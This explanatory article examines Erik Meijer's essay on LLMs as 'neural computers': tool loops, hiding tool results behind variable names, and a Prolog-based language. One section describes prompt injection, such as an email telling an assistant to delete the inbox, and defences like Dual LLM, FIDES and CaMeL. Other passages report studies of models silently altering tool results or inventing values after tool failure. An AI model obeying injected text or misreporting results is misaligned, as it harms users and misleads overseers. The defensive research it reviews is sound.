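# Erik Meijer's "Virtual Machinations": large language models as neural computers

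## The essay and its picture of a language model as a computer

A large language model (LLM, or simply "the model"), which most people know as a chatbot, is a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. The context is the text the model is given when it predicts, including the user's question and whatever else someone has put there. In *Virtual Machinations*, the programming-language designer Erik Meijer (2024) argues that a model that can call outside programs is the core of a new kind of computer, which non-programmers could learn to program.

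Meijer is a Dutch computer scientist who has spent much of his career bringing ideas from functional programming, the style of the research language Haskell, into mainstream software. According to AI Engineer's conference biography *Erik Meijer*, he worked at Microsoft from around 2000 to 2013, where he helped to shape LINQ, which lets programmers write database-style queries inside ordinary code, and Reactive Extensions, which applies similar queries to streams of events. He became an engineering director at Facebook, now Meta, in 2015 and left in 2024. The essay appeared in the May/June 2024 issue of *ACM Queue* (volume 22, issue 3), a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery.

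Meijer uses "neural computer" to mean the whole assembly of the model, its tools and the ordinary software that connects them, which he calls the reasoning engine. He kept the name afterwards, and in a conference talk that October, *From AI Software Engineers to AI Knowledge Workers* (2024), he called his version of the machine Automind. The essay argues from short transcripts and formal rules and contains no measurements, so evidence on how well such a machine works has to come from other people's research.

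### The database and its query engine

Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, starts from a view he thinks many people hold, that a model is a database of compressed world knowledge. Training has packed the knowledge into billions of numerical weights instead of rows and columns, and the user queries it in plain language instead of SQL. He finds this incomplete rather than wrong, and takes it literally enough to ask what the query engine is. His answer is the next-token function,

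$$\mathit{next} : \text{token}^* \to \mathbb{P}(\text{token}),$$

which takes any finite sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each token that could follow. Given "The capital of France is", it might put most of its probability on "Paris" and scatter the rest. A larger function, LLM, applies *next* over and over to produce a whole answer. At each step a sampling method picks one token from the distribution, and settings such as temperature control how often it picks an unlikely one. This is where the model parts company with a conventional database, since the same query can bring back different answers.

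Meijer then drops the probabilities and keeps only the question of what can follow what. That lets him use big-step semantics, a notation from programming-language theory that defines the final results a program can produce. Each rule has premises above a line and a conclusion below it. Write $q \to t$ for "*t* is a possible next token after *q*" and $q \Downarrow r$ for "*r* is a possible answer to *q*". In standard notation, his account of generation comes to two rules:

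$$\frac{}{q \Downarrow \varepsilon}\;(\text{stop}) \qquad\qquad \frac{q \to t \qquad q\,t \Downarrow r}{q \Downarrow t\,r}\;(\text{extend})$$

Under the stop rule, the rest of the answer is the empty sequence $\varepsilon$. This rule applies when the model predicts a special stop token, reaches its output limit or has finished. Under the extend rule, the model predicts a token *t*, which goes on the end of *q*. The rest of the answer is then *t* followed by *r*, where *r* is the answer that the longer text leads to. For the question about France, the extend rule applies twice, adding "Paris" and then a full stop. The stop rule then applies, and the complete answer is "Paris."

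The notation is compact, and the essay's later rules all build on it, but these rules do not distinguish a token of probability 0.95 from one of probability 0.0001. A model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability above zero, so unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely ones, nearly any text counts as a possible answer to nearly any question. The rules describe how a computation is put together, but not how often it gives a correct result.

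### Context as memory, retrieval as paging

Some knowledge will lie outside a model's weights, however many it has. Meijer mentions events after the training data ends, the current conversation, and private data whose access rights may change. It isn't practical to retrain a model each time someone changes a file's permissions. The remedy is to put the missing text into the context and ask the model to use it. The essay therefore compares the context to a computer's working memory, or RAM. Meijer adds that access to the context is not really random, because models seem to attend more to the beginning and end of a long context than to the middle.

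A language model's working memory, its context window, is limited. By Meijer's account, the largest models in wide use in early 2024 accepted 128,000 to 200,000 tokens (the upper figure is roughly 500 printed pages) and wrote at most about 4,000. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a survey of attempts to describe AI systems in terms of computer hardware, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) put typical windows at 128,000 to one million tokens, but warn that the length a model accepts differs from the length it can use well. So the limit Meijer described is less severe now, but it remains.

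Meijer takes his solution from operating systems. Virtual memory lets a program run as if the machine had far more memory than it does. The operating system keeps most of the data on disk, in blocks called pages, and moves pages into RAM as the program needs them. Retrieval-augmented generation does something similar for a model. Software turns the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. The software then searches a store of documents for the passages with the closest embeddings and copies them into the context before the model answers.

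The parallel is good engineering intuition, but it is weaker than it looks. Lin and colleagues point out that a page comes back from disk byte for byte, whereas context management often summarises and so loses detail. They also note that a page table locates the exact page needed, while a similarity search finds only passages that seem relevant. In addition, when a program touches a page that is not in memory, the hardware raises a fault and the program waits, but a model gets no such signal when its context lacks the relevant fact.

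One of the essay's examples looks like an instance of this, though Meijer presents it as a success. He pastes into the context a forecast that is time-stamped 7:30 a.m. and reads "Today. 55°/39°", then asks for the current temperature in Palo Alto. The model answers 55°F. The two numbers in such a forecast are normally the day's high and low, so the text probably didn't include the temperature at 7:30.

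### Tools and the ReAct loop

Weather data changes too fast to suit a document store, so the model needs tools, which are outside programs that look something up or calculate it. A tool call is text in which the model names a tool and its arguments so that other software can run it.

Most systems treat tools as functions, which take arguments and return one result. Meijer prefers to treat them as relations. A relation is a set of pairs, such as pairs of a city and its weather, which might include ("Palo Alto", "Rainy and 40°F"). A city may appear in several pairs, so relations suit tools that do not always return the same answer, including tools that are themselves built on a model. Meijer finds the usual name for that last arrangement, "multi-agent system", a bit pretentious, since nobody calls an object-oriented program a multi-object system. With relations, the model writes a call's argument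 and result side by side in one expression, before the result has been computed.

The loop that runs these calls is a version of ReAct, short for "reason and act", a 2022 technique in which a model alternates between explaining its next step and calling a tool. If a prompt has described a tool named WEATHER and the user asks for the current weather in Palo Alto, the model writes that it will use the tool and continues with `[WEATHER("Palo Alto", "Rainy and 40°F")]`. The argument is sensible, but the model has made up the weather because it has no access to current weather data. Without intervention, it would go on to tell the user that Palo Alto is wet and cold.

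The reasoning engine stops generation at the closing bracket, discards the invented weather, and runs the real tool on "Palo Alto", which returns "Sunny and 80°F". It then writes `[WEATHER("Palo Alto", "Sunny and 80°F")]` into the context and resumes generation from there. The model then outputs that it is sunny and 80 degrees and makes no further call, so the loop ends.

The rules for this loop extend the ones for generation. Let *u* be the user's question and *c* the tool calls completed so far, an empty list at the start, and write $(u, c) \Rightarrow r$ when the loop can end with the result *r*. If the model produces an answer *a* that contains no tool call, the loop is over:

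$$\frac{u\,c \Downarrow a}{(u, c) \Rightarrow c\,a}\;(\text{finish, where } a \text{ contains no call})$$

Otherwise the model has written a call to some tool *f* with an argument *e* and a made-up result *w*:

$$\frac{u\,c \Downarrow [f(e, w) \qquad f(e) \Downarrow v \qquad (u,\; c\,[f(e, v)]) \Rightarrow r}{(u, c) \Rightarrow r}\;(\text{call})$$

The invented *w* appears only in the first premise. The tool supplies *v*, the engine records the call with *v* in it, and everything that follows depends on *v*. The argument *e*, however, goes to the tool exactly as the model wrote it. The rules also don't guarantee that the loop ends. Big-step semantics covers only runs that finish, so a model that kept calling tools forever would have no result under these rules.

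Even when the call is right, the model has direct access to *v* and may change the value when it writes its answer. To prevent this, Meijer gives the model only a name for the value, much as processor instructions refer to registers.

### The model as a branch predictor

With the loop in place, Meijer matches the parts of his machine to those of an ordinary computer.

| Conventional computer | Neural computer |
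|---|---|
| Main memory | The context |
| Disk | Documents stored outside the model |
| Virtual memory | Retrieval of documents into the context |
| Instruction set | The available tools |
| Control unit | The reasoning engine |
| Arithmetic logic unit | The running tool |
| Registers | Named variables kept by the engine |
| Branch predictor | The model |

The last row is surprising. Most people who compare a model to a computer make it the processor, but Meijer gives it the much humbler role of branch predictor. A processor works on several instructions at once, and it often reaches a branch in the program before it knows which path to take. For example, it may reach the instruction "if the balance is below zero, jump to the overdraft routine" before the balance has arrived from memory. The branch predictor guesses from what happened before, and the processor starts on the guessed path.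 If the balance arrives and the guess was wrong, the processor discards that work and takes the other path.

A bad guess by a branch predictor therefore only slows the program down. A processor without one would still give the same results, but Meijer's machine would have nothing to run without the model. Meijer concedes this difference when he writes that his predictor "completely hallucinates the program that it executes one instruction at a time", whereas an ordinary one guesses the path through a program that already exists.

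Meijer mentions this in a single sentence, but it deserves more. A University of Virginia course page describes a control unit as including a program counter, which holds the memory address of the next instruction. The reasoning engine has no equivalent because it has no stored program to step through. The model's output is itself the next instruction, so there is no stored instruction to check it against. Suppose a user asks for the weather in the town between Mountain View and Menlo Park, meaning Palo Alto, and the model calls the weather tool for Sunnyvale. The engine runs the call as written and inserts an accurate report for the wrong town.

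Some bad guesses cause errors that the engine can detect. If the model passes a word where a tool expects a number, the tool crashes, and Meijer would have the engine back up and get an alternative from the model. A valid call to the wrong tool, or with the wrong argument, causes no such error. Backing up also can't recall an e-mail that a tool has already sent, whereas a processor can discard work on a path it should not have taken. Meijer later started from such irreversible side effects in *Guardians of the Agents*, and his eventual solution was to verify a program before running any of it.

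The hardware comparison fits much better at a lower level. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them, keeping those it accepts and replacing the rest. Lin and colleagues compare this technique to branch prediction, and the match is close because the larger model determines which guesses are correct. The benefit is speed, as in a processor. *llms systems* (2023), a set of notes on processor techniques and language models, gives a speedup of at least two times when even simpler predictors draft for the small model. In *The Case for Learning Machine Language*, Liu, Liang and colleagues apply language modelling to processor instructions to predict real branches. The processor can catch a wrong prediction there like any other, because running the program shows which branch is correct.

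### Other pictures of the model as a computer

The idea was already circulating when Meijer wrote. In September 2023 Karpathy (2023), a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, described models as "the kernel process of a new Operating System". A kernel is the central program that allocates a machine's memory and devices. Two months later he posted the sketch of an "LLM OS" that the essay cites, in which the model is the central processor. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, he described models as a new kind of computer that people program in English. In a later version, summarised in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, the model is an interpreter and the context is the program. Karpathy has thus given the model four different roles. The differences matter little in a slogan, but anyone designing such a system has to decide which part determines what happens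 next and which part carries it out.

Meijer objects to how MemGPT, a 2023 system, manages memory. Like Meijer's design, MemGPT treats the context as main memory and outside storage as disk, but the model controls what moves between them through function calls. Meijer wants this handled outside the model, because in a real computer the operating system, not the processor, manages virtual memory. He describes AIOS, an "agent operating system" from 2024, as having a scheduler and memory manager implemented with models. Lin and colleagues describe the same system as a separate kernel of services around the model, and report that it ran agents up to 2.1 times faster. If they are right, AIOS is closer to Meijer's design than he acknowledges. He considers the reasoning language that runs on top of the machine to be unique to his approach.

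A stricter claim comes from computability theory, where a machine is universal if it can simulate any other computing machine. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, built a small computer with Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B as its processor and a dictionary of named values as its memory. Each cycle fetches a stored prompt, fills in values from memory, sends the text to the model and stores the assignments the model writes. The prompts encode a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, a 0 under the reading head means "write 0, move right, go to state B", and a 1 means "write 1, move right, stay in A". The model has to identify which case applies and write the matching assignments.

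In Schuurmans's setup the model executes instructions, whereas in Meijer's machine it proposes them for something else to execute. Schuurmans had his program before the run began, and it had a finite number of cases, so he could check the model's output for errors in every one. That check isn't possible for a program that the model makes up as it runs.

His machine relied on outside code to parse the model's output, and Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, consider this a weakness because the parsers do some of the computing. Their own construction removes the parsers. It uses a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that reads the symbols at the front of a string, appends an output at the back according to a fixed rule, deletes the first symbol and repeats. They show that 2,027 such rules over 262 symbols are enough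 for universal computation, and that one prompt makes Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly. Something still has to store the growing string and move the model's window along it, but this is only bookkeeping. The result shows that a model can act as a general-purpose processor when given the program. Meijer is relying on a different ability, coming up with the right program from a question in English, and universality is no evidence that a model has it.

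Two papers from 2026 show how much the vocabulary has changed. Lin and colleagues treat the model as the processor and the surrounding agent software as the operating system. They divide the system into a "probabilistic execution plane", where the model generates, and a "deterministic control plane" of ordinary code, which must approve any action with side effects. This is nearly Meijer's split between model and reasoning engine under different labels, with more emphasis on permissions and logging. Their paper is a survey with no new experiments, but it cites an independent study of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which found that about 1.6% of the code is AI decision logic and the rest is machinery for safety controls, tools and context. Lines of code are a crude measure of importance, but the engine, which looks like a few lines of glue code in Meijer's transcripts, is most of what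 the engineers had to write in a working product.

The other paper uses Meijer's own term for something he would hardly recognise. For Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, a neural computer is a single network that holds computation, memory, input and output in one learned internal state. At each step the network updates that state from the current screen image and the user's action, then generates the next image:

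$$s' = F(s, x, a), \qquad x' \sim G(s')$$

where *s* is the internal state, *x* the screen and *a* the action, and a prime marks the new value. Training shapes both *F*, which updates the state, and *G*, which gives the probabilities from which the network draws the next screen. No separate program or operating system runs underneath. The authors distinguish this sharply from an AI agent, which they define as a system that gets its tasks done through existing software and whose "source of truth" lies in outside tools and environments. By that definition Meijer's neural computer is an agent.

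Their prototypes, adapted from a video-generation model, learned to draw readable terminal windows and to follow a cursor, but they were bad at arithmetic. New prompts raised the score on one set of symbolic tests from 4% to 83% without any change to the network, and the authors conclude that current models of this type are strong at rendering rather than reasoning. Meijer's design avoids this difficulty by sending arithmetic to a calculator.

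## Hiding tool results from the model behind variable names

Meijer gives an example of a model changing a tool's result. A weather tool returns "Sunny and 10000°F" for Palo Alto, and the model tells the user that it is sunny and 100°F. A year later, *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility* (2025) added an example in which a calculator returns 0 for 1+2 and the model answers 3. The user does not learn what the tool returned in either case.

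His argument comes to four steps:

1. Developers give a model tools because it cannot do certain calculations or get current data.
2. A model that sees a tool's result may replace it with a value that fits its training better.
3. Nobody can build a reliable system on values that may change between the tool and the user.
4. The model should therefore handle the names of values and never the values.

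The conclusion rests on an unstated assumption that the tool's value is better than the one the model would substitute. Meijer's own examples don't fit this assumption, because both tools are broken and in the second case the model is right. The model's error was failing to report the discrepancy. In the follow-up, Meijer says that a model standing in for a computer should execute instructions "without questioning how or why". There is a practical case for this, since a technician who sees 10000°F knows that the sensor needs replacing but would not know it from seeing 100°F.

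The assumption is safer for some models than for others. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2026) had seven models answer the same questions twice, once from memory only and once with tools only. The two answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o conflicted on 14.1% of the questions. Only the tool-based answer was right for 7.2% of all questions, and only the remembered answer for 2.7%. For a small Llama 3 model from Groq, those figures were 1.2% and 38.1%, presumably because it used its tools badly.

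### Variable passing step by step

Meijer models this on processor instructions such as `ADD r3, r1, r2`, which work the same way whatever numbers the registers contain. In the neural computer, the engine keeps a table of variables and their values, called the environment. The model sees only the variable names, which begin with @. A system message instructs it to supply one of these names with every tool call instead of a made-up result.

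Meijer's example is the question "What is the weather between Mountain View and Menlo Park?"

| Step | What the model's context gains | What the environment holds | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks | The question | Nothing | The question |
| The model works out the town and starts a call | "The city between Mountain View and Menlo Park is Palo Alto", then `[WEATHER("Palo Alto", @weatherPaloAlto)` | Nothing | The sentence about Palo Alto |
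| The engine runs the tool | A closing bracket | @weatherPaloAlto = "Sunny and 80°F" | Nothing new |
| The model starts its answer | "The current weather in Palo Alto is", then `[@weatherPaloAlto` | The same | "The current weather in Palo Alto is Sunny and 80°F" |
| The engine resumes generation and the model makes no more calls | A closing bracket | The same | Nothing new |

The 80°F result never appears in the second column. The model has to use the variable name it chose, @weatherPaloAlto, to identify the weather it requested.

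Three rules describe the process. Write σ for the environment, *q* for the question and everything the model has written so far, and $(\sigma, q) \Rightarrow \sigma'$ when a run that starts with σ and *q* can end with the environment σ′. The notation $\sigma \vdash e \Downarrow v$ means that the expression *e* has the value *v* once the engine has looked up its variables in σ. Leaving out the model's explanatory sentences, the rules in standard notation are:

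$$\frac{q \Downarrow a}{(\sigma, q) \Rightarrow \sigma}\;(\text{finish, where } a \text{ contains no call or expression})$$

$$\frac{q \Downarrow [e \qquad \sigma \vdash e \Downarrow v \qquad (\sigma,\; q\,[e]) \Rightarrow \sigma'}{(\sigma, q) \Rightarrow \sigma'}\;(\text{show } v \text{ to the user})$$

$$\frac{q \Downarrow [f(e, @x) \qquad \sigma \vdash f(e) \Downarrow v \qquad (\sigma[@x \mapsto v],\; q\,[f(e, @x)]) \Rightarrow \sigma'}{(\sigma, q) \Rightarrow \sigma'}\;(\text{bind})$$

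Here $\sigma[@x \mapsto v]$ is the old environment with *v* recorded under the name @x. Where the ReAct rule added $[f(e, v)]$ to the text, the bind rule adds $[f(e, @x)]$, and *v* goes only into σ. Nothing the model writes afterwards can depend on *v*. (A value that crashes a later tool is a small exception, because the engine then asks the model for an alternative.)

Meijer notes that a processor has a fixed number of registers, while the environment can hold any number of names. A more important difference is that a processor can test a register to decide which instruction comes next, whereas Meijer's model has to decide without access to what the registers contain.

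The follow-up article adapts the method to the function-calling interfaces that AI companies offer. Each tool description gets an extra parameter, `result`, for the variable name. When the user asks for 1+2, the model calls the calculator with the name @Sum, and the engine returns only "@Sum" to the model. The user sees "@Sum=3" in the finished sentence and can then ask for 2×@Sum. An exchange that contains names also works for other numbers, so Meijer can turn an exchange that averages @X and @Y into a reusable definition called `mean`.

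### Hard cases

Variable passing preserves the tool's output even when it is wrong, so the broken weather sensor produces the answer that it is 10000°F in Palo Alto. A person will probably notice the absurd figure, but nobody will see it if the value goes straight into another tool, such as one that sets a thermostat. The engine could reject temperatures outside a sensible range if someone has written that check. The model also loses a chance to catch its own mistakes. If it calls the tool with the wrong town, a visible report headed "Sunnyvale" might prompt it to try again.

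A request is harder to handle when its steps depend on the hidden value, as in "If it's above 90°F, book a table indoors." The model can't see the temperature, so it can't tell whether to make the booking. Either the engine has to run the test, as it does for conditionals in Meijer's later language Universalis, or a tool has to reveal the temperature to the model. Meijer allows for "special privileged tools" that reveal values and expects that they will rarely be needed.

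Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define this limit exactly. They study a "variable passing planner" with the same mechanism as Meijer's. Let *D* be the set of possible states of the data, such as every possible content of an inbox, and let $[\![t]\!](d)$ be the set of action sequences that solve the task *t* when the data are in state *d*. An action here is a tool call or the final response. The task is data-independent if

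$$\bigcap_{d \in D} [\![t]\!](d) \neq \varnothing,$$

which means that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data turn out to be. Without some way to look inside variables, the planner can solve only tasks of this kind. Forwarding the three latest e-mails to a colleague is one. Checking them for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar isn't, because the right calls differ from inbox to inbox. That is a very ordinary thing to ask of an assistant, so Meijer's "rare cases" may not be so rare.

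Their system, FIDES, reveals as little as possible to the planner. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the e-mails and must report whether they contain a meeting request, using only true or false. The planner reads that answer. If it is true, the planner has the second model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar without reading it.

Hiding results also doesn't force the model to use the calculator when both inputs are in the question. The model can work out 3 itself, and the finish rule accepts any answer without a call. It can also call the calculator, bind @Sum and still write "3". Hiding helps more from the second step on. If the value of @temperature is hidden, the model has to use a tool to convert it to Celsius or make something up.

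So the follow-up's claim that indirection "directly resolves inconsistencies in tool usage" looks too strong. The article complains of several inconsistencies, and variable names do nothing about two of them. Asked to add the numbers from 10 down to 0, a model may do the sum itself or send the calculator the invalid expression "10+9+8+...+1+0". And if the developer requires at least one tool call, a model asked for the capital of the USA calculates 2+3 and then keeps calculating. Meijer's complaint of "tool aversion" is also dated. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one 19.8% of the time.

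### How often models change a result

Meijer's transcripts show that a model can overrule a tool, but not how often this happens. In *ClashEval*, the closest measurement from the essay's own time, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, each with a document whose answer they had sometimes altered. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the models kept their own answer in 4% to 7% of cases. When the document was wrong and the model had been right, they adopted the document's error in 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5) of cases. Implausible values had less influence. For example, one document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine as 30 mg. When the researchers changed this to 45 mg, GPT-4o repeated it, but when they changed it to 300 mg, the model gave its own original answer of 20 mg, much as happened with 10000°F.

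Newer models behave similarly. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a program that ran their code, and altered every number the program returned. The smaller errors multiplied or divided the result by up to two, and half of them also reversed its sign. On average, the models passed on the wrong number in 35.5% of runs, ranging from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. For addition the figure was only 13%, so Meijer's calculator transcript shows the usual outcome for a simple sum. In web searches, the models passed on plausible wrong answers in 68% of runs and made-up names or absurd numbers in 36.9%. The remaining runs include other wrong answers as well as cases where a model corrected its tool.

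The runs with correct results matter more for Meijer's argument. Six of the models, tested with an unaltered calculator, gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. Hiding the results would therefore have prevented very few errors in this test, and it would have raised the 35.5% to 100% wherever the model used the variable in its answer.

The silence in Meijer's examples is common, though. When models passed on a wrong value from a search or a calculation, they warned the user in only 4.2% of answers. When Qwen3-30B in thinking mode passed on a wrong value from a calculator, it mentioned a conflict in its reasoning in 87.9% of runs and the correct value in 73%, but it never warned the user in its final answer.

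Evidence from mathematics supports Meijer better. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by open models that write and run code as they reason. When the reasoning and the code disagreed, the models went with their reasoning more than half the time. For each of the four models on each of four test sets, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the model ignored a correct tool result. In one case the code found the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18. These findings may differ from the calculator test because these models have already written a long argument when the tool result arrives.

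Hiding the 17 behind a variable name would have worked in that case. But the model wrote the code, and code can be wrong too. Xu and colleagues instead use token probabilities to measure how confidently the model wrote it. If that confidence is above a threshold, their software prompts the model to accept the result, and otherwise to think again. This method requires the model to see the result, and it raised average scores by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

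Tools can also return nothing usable. Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found that models then gave a dishonest response 14.1% of the time, either stating a value the tool had not returned or inventing a policy or limitation. Requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "FAILED" before its answer cut the rate to 0.87%. Variable passing might also help, because a model that answers with @balance would show the user the error message stored under that name.

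### Hiding as a defence against prompt injection

A year before Meijer's essay, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed almost the same mechanism for a different purpose: to stop prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them. For instance, an assistant asked to summarise an inbox might obey an instruction in an e-mail to "delete all of my emails".

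In Willison's design, a privileged model may call tools but never reads untrusted text. When asked to summarise the latest e-mail, it requests the message and assigns it to $VAR1. It then tells a quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarise $VAR1. Ordinary software stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to the user, while the privileged model receives only the two variable names. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. Neither of Meijer's articles on variable passing cites it.

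Hiding tool results works rather well against the attack. Costa and colleagues ran their planners on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with attacks planted in the data. After removing harmless and misjudged cases, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary planner and none on one that hid every tool result. FIDES, which can reveal hidden values, let 21 through without its security checks and none with them. Without those checks, hiding and revealing values reduced task completion by 6.3% compared with the ordinary planner.

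Simple hiding is not a complete defence, despite its result of zero. An attacker can no longer choose the tool calls but can still corrupt the values inside them. If the assistant looks up Bob's address in some meeting notes, a planted sentence can supply a different address, and the plan will run unchanged and send the document to the wrong person. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language, and, as Willison explains, the system checks at each step that data go only where they should. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

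Another similar technique is already in commercial products. Anthropic's documentation page *Manage tool context* describes programmatic tool calling, in which its model Claude writes one script containing several tool calls and a sandbox runs it. Intermediate results can then stay in the script's variables, as in Meijer's environment. Anthropic gives a more mundane reason for this, which is to save space in the context.

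Meijer's explanation has moved towards Willison's. In 2024 he hid values so that the model could not interfere with them. In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), Meijer writes that an earlier article hid them so that the model "cannot confuse data and instructions". The earlier article's argument was that models skip tools and ignore results, and the closest it came to security was a mention of sensitive information leaking through tool calls. The new reason has much better evidence than the old one. It also suggests a further step, which Meijer takes in the 2025 article. If the model's text cannot depend on any tool result, the model can write the whole program before any tools run.

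## A programming language made of English and logical rules

Meijer wants people to instruct his machine in ordinary words, but he does not think the model should write whole programs in English alone. In the abstract of a May 2024 talk at KotlinConf, a programming conference, he writes that "natural language is inefficient for expressing ideas and instructions precisely". According to the abstract, all programming languages let people name a thing and refer to it by that name (abstraction), and leave named holes for someone to fill in later (parameterization). Meijer's language uses English for the explanations and logical rules for the parts that need these two abilities.

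The rules are Horn clauses, in which one statement holds if all the statements in a list hold. Programs in Prolog, a language from the 1970s, consist of such rules. For example, `grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z)` means that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. To answer a question about grandparents, Prolog replaces it with two questions about parents and continues in this way until it reaches stored facts.

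### From a trace to a rule

Suppose the model has found the weather in Palo Alto with three tool calls. Without the English between them, the calls are a list of goals, which is what stands on the right-hand side of a Prolog rule. To get the left-hand side, Meijer applies two principles that R. D. Tennent described in 1977. Abstraction gives the list a name, WEATHER, and parameterization replaces "Palo Alto" with the variable @city. In plain Prolog layout, the essay's rule is:

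```
WEATHER(@city, @weather) :-
    GEO_CODE(@city, @lat, @lon),
    WEATHER_GOV(@lat, @lon, {... "forecast": @url ...}),
    HTTP_GET(@url, {... "detailedForecast": @weather ...}).
```

For Palo Alto, the rule runs as follows:

1. GEO_CODE looks up the city and sets @lat and @lon to about 37.4 and −122.1.
2. WEATHER_GOV sends the coordinates to the US National Weather Service, which returns a long record. The pattern in braces picks out the field "forecast" and ignores the rest, so @url becomes the address of the forecast.
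3. HTTP_GET fetches that address, and another pattern stores the text of the forecast in @weather.

In the essay, an English sentence introduces each step and square brackets mark the code. Meijer calls this "literate Prolog". Hiding values from the model makes the conversion easier, because the trace contains no coordinates for Palo Alto to find and replace.

Programmers write the three inner tools in a conventional language. Once a user saves the rule, the model can call WEATHER in a single step, and other rules can call it too. Users can also show saved rules to the model as examples of how to use tools. Meijer calls the result a "self-learning system", though the library grows while the model's weights stay the same.

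A mistake in a saved rule recurs every time the model uses the rule. This rule may contain one, since its English describes the current weather but the field it reads holds a forecast. The engine runs the code in the brackets without checking it against the surrounding English. A trace also covers only one run. The National Weather Service forecasts only for the United States, so the rule fails for Amsterdam, and the Palo Alto trace contains no alternative.

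### Why the rules run in one direction

Full Prolog can run many rules backwards. Its `append` rule joins the lists [1] and [2] into [1, 2]. Given only [1, 2], the same rule finds all three ways to split that list in two. This depends on unification, which matches two expressions that may both contain unknowns.

Meijer leaves unification out. Each of his rules has fixed inputs and outputs, every input must have a value before the rule is called, and values flow from left to right. The engine therefore needs only one-way pattern matching, in which all the unknowns are on one side, as when it picks "forecast" out of a record. He argues that most tools have a direction anyway. An addition such as `@X is @Y+@Z` can't run until @Y and @Z have values, and running WEATHER backwards to find a city from its weather is not very useful because so many cities have the same weather. He has also found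 no real use for general unification.

In *Reliable Reasoning Beyond Natural Language*, Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi (2024) had GPT-4 turn word problems into Prolog with English comments, a style close to Meijer's. One puzzle asks for a four-digit number whose digits decrease from left to right and add up to 20. The last digit is odd, one digit is four times another, and the middle two differ by more than 3. GPT-4 wrote these conditions down much as the puzzle states them, and Prolog searched for digits that satisfied them all and found 9821. When GPT-4 reasoned in text alone, it answered 9731, claiming that 3 is four times 1.

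None of the digits has a value at the start, so under Meijer's restrictions none of the conditions could run. The model would have to write the search itself. Borazjanizadeh and Piantadosi say one advantage of Prolog is that the model doesn't have to put the steps in the right order. Meijer's left-to-right rule removes this advantage. The loss matters little in programs that fetch data and pass it on, like most of his examples, but it would matter a good deal for timetables or planning.

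### Backing up after an error

When a tool call fails, Meijer's engine backs up and prompts the model for an alternative. If the weather service rejects the coordinates of Amsterdam, for example, the model might generate a call to a different service. Prolog backtracks similarly, but its alternatives come from the rules in the program, whereas a model can keep generating new ones.

Retrying a lookup is harmless because a lookup changes nothing. But suppose a program e-mails a client to propose a meeting and then calls a calendar tool, which rejects the date. The engine tries other calendar calls. If those fail too, it backs up to before the e-mail, and the next attempt may send a second e-mail with a different date. The engine can restore its own variables, but it cannot unsend the first e-mail. "Virtual Machinations" treats lookups and actions alike and does not discuss this problem. One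 remedy would be to forbid backing up past an irreversible step, but then someone would have to mark which tools are irreversible.

Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025), in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, measured how much retrying helps. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Prolog for school arithmetic problems and tested it on 375 of them. The model got either one attempt or up to 20, stopping at the first program that returned a number. Retrying raised accuracy from 85.3% to 89.9% with a prompt that asked for numbered reasoning steps, and from 34.4% to 66.9% with a prompt that made the model define every number as a named fact. Nearly all the remaining errors under the second prompt came from programs that ran normally but returned a wrong number, which backtracking can't fix because no step fails.

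### The trace as "mentalese"

Meijer describes the trace as a look inside the model's "mind" and as the "mentalese" of language models. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1975 theory, mentalese is the inner language in which people think. Meijer again calls the language the machine's Mentalese in the abstract of his October 2024 talk. By using the word, he makes two claims that need different kinds of support.

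The claim that the trace is the program that runs holds by construction, because the engine executes the calls in the trace and no others. Anyone who has the trace and the tools' results can work out what the machine did. (The engine doesn't execute the English, including such steps as working out that the town between Mountain View and Menlo Park is Palo Alto.)

It is an empirical question whether the trace also shows how the model arrived at the program. A model could choose a call for one reason and write down a different one, and the engine would still run the call.

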